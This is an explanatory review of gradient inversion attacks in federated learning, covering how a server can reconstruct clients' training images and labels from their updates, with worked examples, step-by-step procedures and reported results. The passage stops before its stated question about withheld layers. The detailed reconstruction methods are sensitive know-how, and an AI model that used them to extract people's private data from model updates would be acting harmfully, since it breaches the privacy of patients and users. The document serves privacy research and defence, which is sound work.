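# Privacy leaks and adversarial attacks through client updates in federated learning, and whether withholding layers from the server prevents them

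## How federated learning works and what the server sees

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without collecting that data in one place. Each party, or client, such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server. The server averages the changes and sends the improved model back, and the cycle repeats. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, by McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016), introduced the name. Its motivating examples were the photos people take on their phones and everything they type into them, including passwords.

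Google still uses federated training, combined with synthetic data, for the language models in Gboard, its phone keyboard (Xu and Zhang, 2025, *Synthetic and federated*). Medical researchers have a different reason to use it, which is that the total number of patients may be large while their records are scattered across many health systems that cannot easily pool them (Boutros, 2026, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*).

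Keeping data with the client does not by itself keep it private, because the client computes its update from that data. McMahan and colleagues point out in a footnote that if the model's input marks which words a user has typed, with zeros for the rest of the vocabulary, the non-zero entries of the update reveal exactly which words those were. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, states that the basic method provides no formal privacy guarantee. In a 2025 briefing, the data protection authorities of the European Union and Spain warn against assuming that updates are anonymous data. One proposed remedy is for each client to withhold some of the model's layers from the server.

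### A small image classifier

One network in McMahan and colleagues' experiments is small enough to follow number by number. It recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. It takes each image as a list of 784 numbers and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit.

The network has three layers. A layer is a row of units, and each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The weights and constants are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The first layer has 200 units, each with 784 weights and a constant, or 157,000 parameters. The second has another 200 units and 40,200 parameters. The last has ten units, one per digit, and 2,010 parameters, which brings the total to 199,210.

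The first two layers form the feature extractor, which turns pixels into 200 numbers that are useful for telling digits apart. The last layer, the head, turns those numbers into a prediction. A client that withholds the head holds back about 1% of the parameters, compared with 79% for the first layer.

The loss measures the network's error and is high when the network gives the right digit a low probability. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Training lowers the loss by moving each parameter a small step in the direction opposite in sign to its gradient entry. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

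A gradient therefore contains one number for each model parameter. If a client computes it on a single image, an attacker has 199,210 numbers from which to work out 784 pixels. Many of those numbers are redundant, but there are still enough to encode the whole image. If the client computes the gradient on 600 images at once, the attacker has to work out 470,400 pixels from the same 199,210 numbers, which looks much harder.

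### One round of training

McMahan and colleagues divided MNIST among 100 clients with 600 images each. In their method, federated averaging or FedAvg, one round goes as follows.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients, say ten of the hundred, and sends each of them the current parameters $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ splits its $n_k$ examples into small batches. For every batch $b$ it computes the gradient of the loss $\ell$ and takes one step, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. It may go through its data several times. With batches of ten images and five passes, a client takes 300 steps.
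3. The client sends its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$ to the server.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving each client a weight in proportion to its data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

The sum is over the chosen clients, and $n$ is the total number of examples they hold. Each client holds 600 images, so each has a weight of one tenth. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$.

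Averaging the parameters of two networks often does not give a sensible network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images. When the two started from different random parameters, their average was a bad model. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either of them. FedAvg depends on this, so clients start every round from the same parameters, except in layers that stay on the client, which are never reset to common values.

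FedSGD is the simpler relative. Each client computes one gradient $g_k$ over all its data at the parameters $w_t$ and sends that, and the server takes the step itself:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

For an attacker at the server, the two methods yield different things. In FedAvg the server knows $w_t$, because it sent it, and can subtract it from what comes back. If the client took $u$ steps on batches $b_1, \dots, b_u$, the difference is

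$$w_{t+1}^k - w_t = -\eta \sum_{s=1}^{u} \nabla \ell\big(w^{(s-1)}; b_s\big), \qquad w^{(0)} = w_t$$

If a client takes a single local step, the server can divide the update by $-\eta$ to recover the gradient exactly, so FedAvg leaks the same information as FedSGD. After 300 steps, the same division gives only the sum of 300 gradients, each computed at different parameters. The server knows the parameters before the first step and after the last, but not the 299 sets in between, and it does not know which images were in which batch. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that local training over several steps by itself offers some resistance to gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training examples from an update.

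FedAvg also needs fewer rounds than FedSGD, so each client sends fewer updates. McMahan and colleagues trained a larger digit classifier, with 1,663,370 parameters, to 99% accuracy, using a tenth of the clients in each round. This took 626 rounds with FedSGD and 20 with FedAvg at the 300 local steps described above. An average client would have sent about 63 gradients with FedSGD and two parameter changes with FedAvg.

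That gap narrows when clients hold different kinds of data. In a second version of the experiment, most clients had images of only two digits, and FedAvg needed 229 rounds while FedSGD needed 483. Real clients' data is closer to this case than to an even shuffle, since the data from one person's phone or one hospital's patients rarely resembles that of the whole population.

### Who can attack

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but studies what it receives. In plain FedAvg, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, it can inspect every message that clients send in every round, and it knows the model's structure and training procedure. McMahan and colleagues observed that the server doesn't need to store an update after applying it or know who sent it. Discarding updates and not identifying senders would be good practice, but a client can't easily check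 whether the server does so.

Papers differ in what they assume a passive attacker can see, and a result obtained under one assumption is weak evidence about another. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) assumes that the attacker observes only the averaged gradient, never another participant's own. That fits a curious client, or a server in a system with secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals to the server only the sum of the updates. It does not fit the server in plain FedAvg, which has to read each update to average them. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) assumes that the passive attacker sees both the global model and the target client's updated model in a given round.

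A malicious server alters the model it sends out so that the update it gets back exposes more of the data. It can change the parameters or the architecture, and it can target one client in chosen rounds. The client receives the altered model, however, and could notice the change. Guo and colleagues judge these attacks easy to detect and recommend that clients check every incoming model. On a phone, though, the company that runs the server often also writes the client's software, so the check depends on trusting that company.

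A client sees less of the other clients' updates than the server does. It receives the global model in the rounds it joins. If it joins two in a row, it can subtract one model from the next and remove its own contribution, which leaves the weighted average of everyone else's updates. With ten participants, that average combines nine updates, but with two it is the other client's update, up to a scale factor. *Threats to Federated Learning* summarizes which attacks each party can carry out, and lists reconstruction of training inputs as possible only for the server, and membership and property inference as possible for both the server and the participants.

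A hostile client, though, has a working copy of the model that the other clients use and can run any computation on it. It can also send the server a poisoned update, and the server cannot inspect the data used to compute it.

If a client and the server exchange unencrypted messages, an eavesdropper on their connection learns as much about that client as the server does. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, add that such a "middleman" may replace or tamper with messages. Ordinary encryption of the connection prevents most of this, but it doesn't protect the client's messages from the server, which decrypts them.

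### Five kinds of harm

NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines the main attacks on machine-learning systems. Its definitions are applied below to the digit classifier, where each client is a person who has written some digits.

- Reconstruction recovers the content of the training data, here the images of someone's handwriting.
- Membership inference establishes whether a particular image, or a particular person's images, was in the training set.
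- Attribute or property inference deduces something the model was never meant to predict, such as whether the writer is left-handed. NIST separates facts about single records (attributes) from facts about the data as a whole (properties).
- An adversarial example is an input with a slight change that makes a finished model misread it, such as a 3 with a few altered pixels that the classifier takes for an 8.
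- A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and sets off later with a trigger, so that any digit with a small mark in the corner comes out as a 7.

The first three attacks breach privacy, and the server is in the best position to carry them out. NIST mainly discusses attackers who query a finished model from outside. A federated learning server has much more information because it sees how the model changes in response to each client's data. The last two attacks corrupt the model's predictions, and the attacker is likely to be another client. NIST notes that model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the parameters directly, is most prevalent in federated learning because clients routinely submit model updates.

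### Withheld, frozen and encrypted layers

A server may be unable to read a layer's updates for three different reasons, which studies of "partial" sharing do not always distinguish.

| Layers | Who trains them | Who sees them | Averaged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Every client | The server sees each client's update; clients see the average | Yes |
| Withheld | Each client, on its own data | Only that client | No |
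| Frozen | Nobody | Server and clients all know the fixed values; there is no update | No need, since all copies are identical |
| Encrypted | Every client | The server cannot read any client's update; whoever holds the key can read the average | Yes |

Personalised federated learning, in which each client ends up with its own model, usually withholds layers from the server. FedPer and FedRep keep the head on the client, and LG-FedAvg keeps the feature extractor there. Freezing layers is common when clients adapt a large pretrained model by training only small modules added to it. Encryption would be pointless if the server could decrypt a single client's contribution, so *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* considers giving the key to an outside party or splitting it among the participants.

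In the digit classifier, the server receives no update for the head whether it is frozen or withheld. The server knows every value in a frozen head and can run it, but it has to guess the values in a withheld one. The updates the client does share still depend on the withheld head, as well as on the images, because the client computes gradients for the first two layers by passing the output error backwards through the head.

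Withholding layers also affects attacks by other clients. If a hostile client's model has a different head from its victim's, an adversarial example or backdoor that works on the hostile client's copy may fail on the victim's. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens and how well withholding layers protects clients from the server.

The question is whether withholding layers reduces each of the five harms, and how much accuracy it loses. The accuracy of a personal model depends on whose data is used to test it. Suppose a client has only 3s and 8s. If it withholds the head, it trains that head to separate two digits, which is easier than separating ten, so it may well do better than the common model on its own images. It would probably misclassify 5s. A published accuracy for a method that withholds layers may come from a test on each client's own data or from a test on all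 classes.

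## Reconstructing training examples from a full update

When a client sends the server a gradient covering every layer, an attacker can use it to reconstruct training data in two ways. In some layers, a simple division recovers the layer's exact input. The attacker can also guess an input, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the guess until that gradient matches the client's. Later attacks combine these methods or train a neural network to reconstruct the data.

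In most of the experiments, the attacker is an honest-but-curious server and the client takes one training step on a few images, which makes it easier to attack than most real clients.

### Dividing one gradient by another

The exact method works on a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every input. All three layers of the digit classifier are of this kind. If the layer's input is $x$, unit $i$ computes

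$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j + b_i$$

where the $W_{ij}$ are its weights and $b_i$ is its constant, or bias. Most networks then apply an activation function to $z_i$. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero.

The weights and bias of unit $i$ affect the loss $\ell$ only through $z_i$. Raising the bias by a small amount raises $z_i$ by the same amount. Raising the weight $W_{ij}$ by that amount changes $z_i$ by $x_j$ times as much. So

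$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}\, x_j = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i}\, x_j$$

Row $i$ of the weight gradient is the layer's input multiplied by the bias gradient of unit $i$, which is a single number. Dividing the row by that number recovers the input.

If a unit has the input $(2, -1, 3)$ and a bias gradient of 0.4, its weight gradient is $(0.8, -0.4, 1.2)$. The server receives both gradients, divides the weight gradient by 0.4 and recovers the input $(2, -1, 3)$.

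In the digit classifier, dividing a first-layer unit's 784 weight gradients by its bias gradient recovers the whole image. This works for any unit whose bias gradient isn't zero, and every such unit gives the same image. A ReLU unit with a negative sum outputs zero, so all its gradients are zero.

The attacker doesn't need to know the layers above, the label or the loss function, because they affect the gradient of unit $i$ only through $\partial \ell / \partial z_i$, which cancels in the division. If a client with a single image withholds the head of the digit classifier but sends the first layer's gradient, the server can still recover the image from it.

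Phong, Aono and colleagues published the formula for single neurons and layers in 2017. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues proved a more general version in *Inverting Gradients* (2020). If a network starts with fully connected layers, at least one of them has a bias, and each of them has some output that affects the loss, then the gradient from a single input determines that input uniquely, whatever layers follow.

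A layer without a bias leaks only slightly less. *Understanding Training-Data Leakage from Gradients in Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Chen and Campbell, 2021) showed that the attacker can divide by $\partial \ell / \partial z_i$ instead, which must be obtained from the layers above. Even without those layers, the attacker has the row $(0.8, -0.4, 1.2)$, which is the input up to an unknown factor. For an image, this factor only changes the contrast or, if it is negative, also turns the image into a negative.

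### Averages over several examples

The division fails when the client averages the gradients of several examples. Add a second example to the batch, with the input $(1, 4, 0)$ and a bias gradient of $-0.1$ at the same unit. Its weight gradient is $(-0.1, -0.4, 0)$. The client sends the averages:

| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| First example | (0.8, −0.4, 1.2) | 0.4 |
| Second example | (−0.1, −0.4, 0) | −0.1 |
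| Average | (0.35, −0.4, 0.6) | 0.15 |

Dividing the average row by 0.15 gives $(2.33, -2.67, 4)$, which is neither input. It equals four thirds of the first input minus one third of the second. The weights are the two inputs' bias gradients divided by their sum. They add up to one but can be negative, so the result need not lie between the two inputs.

Some units mix the examples more than others. If the second bias gradient were $-0.001$, the division would give about $(2.00, -1.01, 3.01)$, close to the first input. If it were zero, the division would return the first input exactly. A ReLU unit that is active for only one image in the batch therefore reveals that image, and Pan and colleagues based a 2022 attack on such units. These units become rarer as the batch grows.

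In principle the mixing can be undone completely. Wang, Lee and Lei (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, proved that one gradient at random parameters identifies every example in a batch, without prior knowledge of what the data look like, if the network is wide enough. Their basic case is a two-layer network with a single output. The gradient for the output weight of hidden unit $j$ is

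$$g_j = \sum_{i} r_i\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x_i)$$

where $w_j$ holds the unit's random input weights, $\sigma$ is the activation function and $r_i$ is the network's error on example $i$. Each unit thus supplies one measurement of the whole batch, taken in a different random direction. From enough measurements the attacker can estimate a sum of three-way products, $\sum_i \lambda_i\, x_i \otimes x_i \otimes x_i$. Many different batches have the same plain average, but when the inputs are linearly independent this sum splits into its parts in only one way. The number of units has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the input, and further with the batch size.

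According to the same paper, a gradient can determine the training images only if it has at least as many entries as there are unknown pixels and labels, so the digit classifier's gradient could determine at most 253 images. A gradient computed on 600 images exceeds that limit, although an attacker who knows what handwriting looks like can also use that knowledge.

### Searching for an input with the same gradient

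Image classifiers rarely start with a fully connected layer, so the division usually gives an attacker the features that reach the upper layers and not the pixels. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, searched for the pixels instead. Let $F(x; W)$ be the model and $\nabla W$ the gradient that the client sent. The attacker looks for the input $x'$ and label $y'$ that minimise

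$$\left\| \frac{\partial \ell\big(F(x'; W),\, y'\big)}{\partial W} - \nabla W \right\|^2$$

This is the squared difference between two gradients, summed over all parameters. The search runs as follows.

1. Fill a dummy image and a dummy label with random numbers.
2. Run them through the model and compute their gradient, as a client would.
3. Measure the squared distance between this gradient and the real one.
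4. Work out how the distance changes with each pixel and each label entry, and move them in the direction that reduces it.
5. Return to step 2 until the distance stops shrinking.

Unlike ordinary training, this procedure holds the parameters fixed and changes the data to fit the gradient. Step 4 takes a second derivative, which causes trouble with ReLU because its slope jumps at zero. Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with the smooth sigmoid function and removed strides, the steps by which a layer skips positions in an image.

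Deep Leakage from Gradients tested its attack on untrained networks, using images of digits, house numbers and faces, as well as CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in 100 classes. With 1,200 iterations per image, the average squared error stayed below 0.03 on all four datasets, where pixels run from 0 to 1. An error of 0.03 means a typical pixel is off by about 17% of the range from black to white, and many reconstructions were much closer. An earlier attack, which used a generative model, had errors above 0.2. Deep Leakage from Gradients also used the same search to recover sentences from a language model.

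The search was slower for a batch of images than for a single image. The average gradient is the same whatever order the images are in, so a batch of eight has 40,320 equally good solutions, and the search is pulled towards many of them at once. Zhu and colleagues got the search to converge by updating one dummy image at a time. The reconstructed images were in a different order from the originals and had more stray pixels than images reconstructed singly.

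### Reading labels from the head

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* treats the label as one more unknown. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, pointed out that the attacker can read it straight from the head. In a classifier trained with the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, the derivative of the loss with respect to output $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

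Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the derivative is negative for the true class and positive for every other class. If the image is a 3 and the model gives 3 a probability of 0.6, the derivative is $-0.4$ for 3 and positive for the nine other digits.

For a fully connected head with a bias, these derivatives are the bias gradient. If the head has no bias, each row of its weight gradient is $p_i - y_i$ times the head's input. That input is never negative when it comes from an activation function such as ReLU or sigmoid, so the true class is the one whose row is negative.

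In 1,000 trials on each dataset, Zhao and colleagues recovered every label. Searching for the image and label together recovered 89.9% of labels on digits, 83.3% on CIFAR-100 and 79.1% on a set of faces with 5,749 classes. Fixing the label first also produced better images. However, their rule for recovering labels needs a separate gradient for each example.

In a batch the signs can cancel. Put the 3 together with an 8, and suppose that the model gives these probabilities:

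| Image | Probability of 3 | Probability of 8 | Derivative for 3 | Derivative for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| An 8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Average | | | −0.1 | 0 |

The bias gradient still shows the 3 but not the 8. Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021), in *See through Gradients*, get around this by using the gradients of individual weights. The weight between feature $m$ and the output for 8 has a negative gradient whenever the 8 activates that feature more strongly than the 3 does, which almost certainly happens for some of the hundreds of features. They take the lowest gradient in each class's row and pick the classes with the lowest values, one per image in the batch. The method assumes that no two images share a label, which is reasonable for small random batches from ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, but not for a client with only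 3s and 8s.

Some training techniques also defeat the sign rule by accident. Label smoothing sets the target for the right class a little below 1, say at 0.9. If the model gives that class 0.95, the derivative is positive. Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, has the same effect. *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Liang and He, 2024) recovers the labels in both cases for single images. A row of the head's weight gradient is the head's input times an unknown factor. The attacker guesses the factor, which gives a candidate input, then runs the head on that input and works out the label that the resulting probabilities imply. Every guess yields a label whose entries add up to one, so the attacker needs another way to choose. With label smoothing, all the wrong classes have equal targets, so the attacker picks the factor that makes them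 equal. On a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, this recovered between 97.6% and 100% of smoothed and mixed labels on three datasets.

All of these methods need the head's gradient. The one for smoothed labels also needs the head's parameters.

### Better distances and knowledge of images

Zhu and colleagues' search works poorly on realistic networks. Geiping and colleagues tested squared distance on a small ResNet that had already been trained, and it failed completely. Their explanation is that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already fits an example, while its direction carries the information about the content. They compared directions only, using the cosine of the angle between the dummy gradient $g'$ and the real gradient $g$:

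$$1 - \frac{\langle g', g \rangle}{\|g'\|\,\|g\|} + \alpha\, \mathrm{TV}(x')$$

The last term, weighted by the constant $\alpha$, is an image prior that penalises inputs that don't look like pictures. It uses total variation (TV), which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for random noise and low for smooth images. Geiping and colleagues also updated the image with Adam instead of L-BFGS, the optimiser Zhu and colleagues had used.

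They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where higher is better. For pixels between 0 and 1, 20 dB means a typical error of about a tenth of the range, and 14 dB about a fifth. They then changed one component of the attack at a time, on a trained 18-layer ResNet with ten images:

| Version of the attack | Quality |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 20.1 dB |
| Without total variation | 20.0 dB |
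| Squared distance instead of cosine | 15.1 dB |
| L-BFGS instead of Adam | 5.1 dB |

The distance and the optimiser mattered far more than the prior. The older recipe still did much better, 46 dB against 18 dB, on the small, smooth, untrained network that Zhu and colleagues had designed it for. An attack that fails on one network can do very well on another, so one failed attack doesn't show that a network is safe.

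Network depth gave little protection. Geiping and colleagues reconstructed ImageNet photographs from the gradients of a trained 152-layer ResNet. They clearly recovered two pictures of tench, a kind of fish, but almost nothing usable of a black swan. Objects often moved from their original positions, and some appeared twice. Reconstructions also took on features typical of the class, such as bluer feathers on a capercaillie. A sharp reconstruction may therefore contain details that were not in the client's photograph.

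Yin and colleagues added stronger priors. Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features and store their usual mean and variance. The attack penalises a guess whose features depart from these statistics at any convolutional layer. It also runs several searches from different random starting points. Each tends to reconstruct the right object in a slightly different position, so the attack aligns the results, averages them and penalises any search whose result is far from the average.

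### Inverting convolutional layers one at a time

The exact method is harder to apply to a convolutional layer, the usual first layer of an image classifier. Such a layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image, and at each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the results. Because the layer reuses the same weights at every position, the gradient of each weight is a sum over all positions. Even for a single image, division therefore returns a blend of patches, just as it returns a blend of examples for a batch in a fully connected layer.

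The attacker can instead treat the gradient as a set of equations. Eltaras, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *R-CONV*, illustrate this with a 3-by-3 image and a 2-by-2 filter. Number the pixels $x_1$ to $x_9$, row by row. The filter fits in four positions and produces four outputs. If $\delta_k$ is the rate at which the loss rises with output $k$, the gradient of the filter's top-left weight is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_1} = \delta_1 x_1 + \delta_2 x_2 + \delta_3 x_4 + \delta_4 x_5$$

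If the attacker knows the $\delta$ values, this is a linear equation in the pixels. One filter has four weights, so it gives four equations for nine unknowns. Three filters give twelve equations, which is normally enough.

To find the $\delta$ values, the attacker starts at the first fully connected layer above the convolutions and works down:

1. Divide that layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient. This gives its input, which is also the output of the last convolutional layer.
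2. Multiply the layer's bias gradients by its weights. This gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of its inputs.
3. Carry these rates back through the activation function. With ReLU, a rate stays the same where the output is positive and becomes zero elsewhere. The results are the $\delta$ values.
4. Solve the equations for the convolutional layer's input, work out the loss rates for that input, and repeat with the layer below until the image is reached.

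Steps 1 and 2 use the fully connected layer's gradient and weights. Unlike simple division, this attack can't start without a layer above the ones it inverts.

Earlier versions relied more on a second set of equations. If the attacker has already reconstructed a layer's outputs, each output is a known weighted sum of unknown pixels. *R-GAP* (2020), by Zhu and Blaschko, was the first attack to work down through a network in this way, and it used both sets. Layers near the image have many outputs, so they provide many of these equations. But the attacker can use them only if the activation function can be reversed, and ReLU can't be, because it turns every negative number into zero.

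The equations often allow more than one possible input. Chen and Campbell compared four versions of a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset. The squared error on two sample images was 0.0001 when the convolutional layers kept plenty of features and about 0.19 when they shrank the image quickly. Errors also build up from layer to layer, since each layer's equations use the reconstruction of the layer above. Jeon and colleagues found in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021) that *R-GAP*'s reconstructions get worse as networks get deeper, even though deeper networks have more parameters.

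Chen and Campbell (2022) combined the two approaches in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*. They solved the equations at each layer, then used a gradient-matching search to choose among the inputs that satisfied them. This improved the reconstructions on networks of two to four layers.

*R-CONV* gets most of its information from the gradient equations, which also work with ReLU. On single small images, it had an average squared error of $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ and took 6 seconds, while *Deep Leakage from Gradients* had an error of 0.09 and took 61 seconds. In a separate comparison, *R-CONV* took 2.5 seconds and *R-GAP* took 232.

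When images are large, there are usually too few gradient equations to reconstruct them. The number of filters the attacker needs is about the number of pixels divided by the number of weights in a filter. That is three filters in the small example, but 502 for a 112-by-112 image and 5-by-5 filters. First layers usually have far fewer. A follow-up paper, *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025), uses output equations for the two convolutional layers nearest the image and gradient equations for the two above them.

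They also extended the attack to batches, starting from the head. When there are many more classes than images, one image usually dominates each class's row of the gradient, so dividing the row by its bias gradient returns roughly that image's features, as in the example with a second bias gradient of $-0.001$. The attack does this for every class and reconstructs an image from each result. For both large images and batches, it requires invertible activation functions, which rules out ReLU.

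### Generators and learned inversion

Total variation describes only crudely what images look like. A generator, a neural network that turns a short list of random numbers into a realistic image, captures much more. Jeon and colleagues search over the generator's inputs, so every guess looks like a plausible picture. They also added a generator to *R-GAP*. It helped a great deal in one or two layers, but the attack failed when they used it in every layer.

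Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, removed the search. The server has the model, so it can compute gradients for its own images and train a second network to turn gradients back into images. When a client's gradient arrives, that network produces the reconstruction in one pass. A simple fully connected network was enough, and training it took about an hour and a half on one graphics card. For larger models, Wu and colleagues shortened the gradient by adding together randomly chosen groups of entries.

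They compared average squared errors on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with LeNet, a small convolutional network of about 15,000 parameters, and with a 20-layer ResNet of 270,000:

| Attack | LeNet, 1 image | LeNet, 4 images | ResNet-20, 1 image | ResNet-20, 4 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 0.022 | 0.105 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.086 |
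| Wu and colleagues | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.038 |

The generator worked best on the small network, and learned inversion worked best on the larger one. The gap between methods widened when clients disguised their gradients. On LeNet, with one image and random noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the gradients, the learned model had an error of 0.012, while both searches had errors above 0.12. An attacker can train the learned model on gradients with the same noise, but a search needs a new objective for each disguise. Stopping a search attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence protects the client.

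Learned inversion needs suitable training images. The main tests used images from the same collection as the private ones, which favours the attacker. Training on about 5,000 images worked nearly as well as training on 50,000. When Wu and colleagues trained the inverter only on classes that the client didn't have, the error became very high, but adding 250 images of the right classes removed most of the increase. They also reduced the error to 0.015 on LeNet without any such images, by generating artificial ones with similar statistics. A server's operator usually chose the model's task, so finding a few hundred relevant images should rarely be difficult.

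### Image sizes and batch sizes

The main attacks recovered the following from complete gradients.

| Attack | Image size | Batch | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Up to 32×32 | Up to 8 | Untrained, sigmoid | Close copies, with some stray pixels |
| Geiping and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | 1 | Trained ResNet-152 | Many objects recognisable |
| Geiping and colleagues | 32×32 | 100 | 32-layer ResNet | A few images recognisable |
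| Yin and colleagues | 224×224 | 8 to 48 | ResNet-50 | Individual photographs with visible detail |
| Eltaras and colleagues, 2025 | 64×64 | 1 | Small convolutional | Nearly perfect |
| Eltaras and colleagues, 2025 | 112×112 | 1 | Small convolutional | Somewhat degraded |
| Eltaras and colleagues, 2025 | 32×32 | 8, 16, 32, 48 | Small convolutional | 8, 15, 24 and 32 images |

In the batch of 100, most images came out unrecognisable, but the pictured object was still easy to identify in a few. An average error over the whole batch would hide the loss of privacy for a client whose photograph is among those few.

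The results for large batches depend on favourable conditions. The batch normalisation prior assumes that the attacker knows the right feature statistics, which Wang and colleagues call a strong assumption in their 2023 proof. Yin and colleagues also need every image in a batch to have a different label, and Eltaras and colleagues need many more classes than images. Guo and colleagues found that images with the same label produce similar gradients, which makes them hard to separate. If a client's photographs are mostly of one thing, they would therefore be harder to reconstruct than the images in these experiments.

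## When reconstruction succeeds in realistic training

Researchers disagree about how often these attacks would work in practice, and their answers influence real projects. In Sweden, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national data protection authority reviewed the pilot and concluded that the providers' model weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract by gradient inversion, and the pilot went no further.

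Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, use this case to argue that such decisions need better evidence. They attacked modern image models and found reconstruction improbable. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, built a stronger attack that reconstructed images under conditions modelled on real federated systems. Both papers assume an honest-but-curious server.

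### What makes an update harder to invert

Guo and colleagues ran the same attack, Geiping and colleagues' cosine search, under different training conditions. They took 64 images from each of four datasets, mostly used an 18-layer ResNet, and gave the attacker the correct labels.

Larger batches and larger images both made the reconstructions worse, because the search has more pixels to find. Guo and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the error:

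$$\|\hat{x} - x^*\| \le \Big(1 - \frac{\mu}{\mu + L}\Big)^{I} \|\hat{x}_0 - x^*\| + \frac{\sqrt{2BCHW(\mu + L)}}{\mu}\,\kappa$$

$x^*$ is the client's batch, $\hat{x}_0$ is the attacker's starting guess and $\hat{x}$ is the guess after $I$ steps. The batch has $B$ images of $H \times W$ pixels in $C$ colour channels. The constants $\mu$ and $L$ describe how sharply the attacker's objective curves, and $\kappa$ limits how much its slope varies between training rounds. The first term shrinks as the search continues, but the second stays the same. The second term is proportional to the square root of the number of pixel values in the batch, so going from one image to 64 multiplies it by eight, and going from 32-by-32 images to 224-by-224 ones multiplies it by seven.

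The bound assumes a bowl-shaped objective with a single lowest point. Two images with the same label break this assumption, because swapping them leaves the gradient unchanged. The bound also limits the total error over the batch, which would grow with the square root of the number of pixels even if the typical error per pixel stayed the same. The evidence that individual images get worse in larger batches therefore comes from the experiments rather than the bound.

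Repeated labels made the attack much less effective. On a batch of four CIFAR-10 images, it scored 22.0 dB when all the labels differed and 14.0 dB when all four images shared one. In the second case, the gradient of one image had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the gradient of the whole batch.

Reconstruction can also get harder as training advances. A trained model produces more similar gradients for different images than an untrained one, and Guo and colleagues' reconstructions were worse on trained models. Fan and colleagues' attack on batches of 32 microscope images of tissue also did worse on a pretrained model (17.7 dB) than on a randomly initialised one (19.6 dB), though the difference became negligible after several rounds of training.

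When a client trains for several local steps, the server doesn't see the individual gradients. Guo and colleagues tested three attackers against FedAvg clients with CIFAR-100 images. One treated the whole update as a single gradient and scored between 10.5 and 11.6 dB, so a typical pixel was off by more than a quarter of the range from black to white. Another simulated the client's training with guessed settings. The third knew the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data, so it could simulate the training closely, but it scored no more than 15.2 dB.

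### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation layers also complicate the attack. In training mode, they rescale features with the current batch's mean and variance. They use stored running averages only in inference mode. To reproduce a client's gradient, an attacker has to rescale features as the client did, but the client's batch statistics are private.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that the code for Geiping and colleagues' early attack gave the attacker the private batch's labels and exact statistics. An attacker who had to estimate the statistics recovered 16 CIFAR-10 images in less detail and could not produce a recognisable version of a single ImageNet photograph.

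Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, pointed out that earlier attacks also assumed clients whose running averages stayed fixed, which is uncommon in practice. Their attack estimates how the averages change from batch to batch, but the estimate gets worse as the client takes more steps. The attack also starts its search from a typical image of the right kind, such as a chest X-ray, which already shares some features with the private images.

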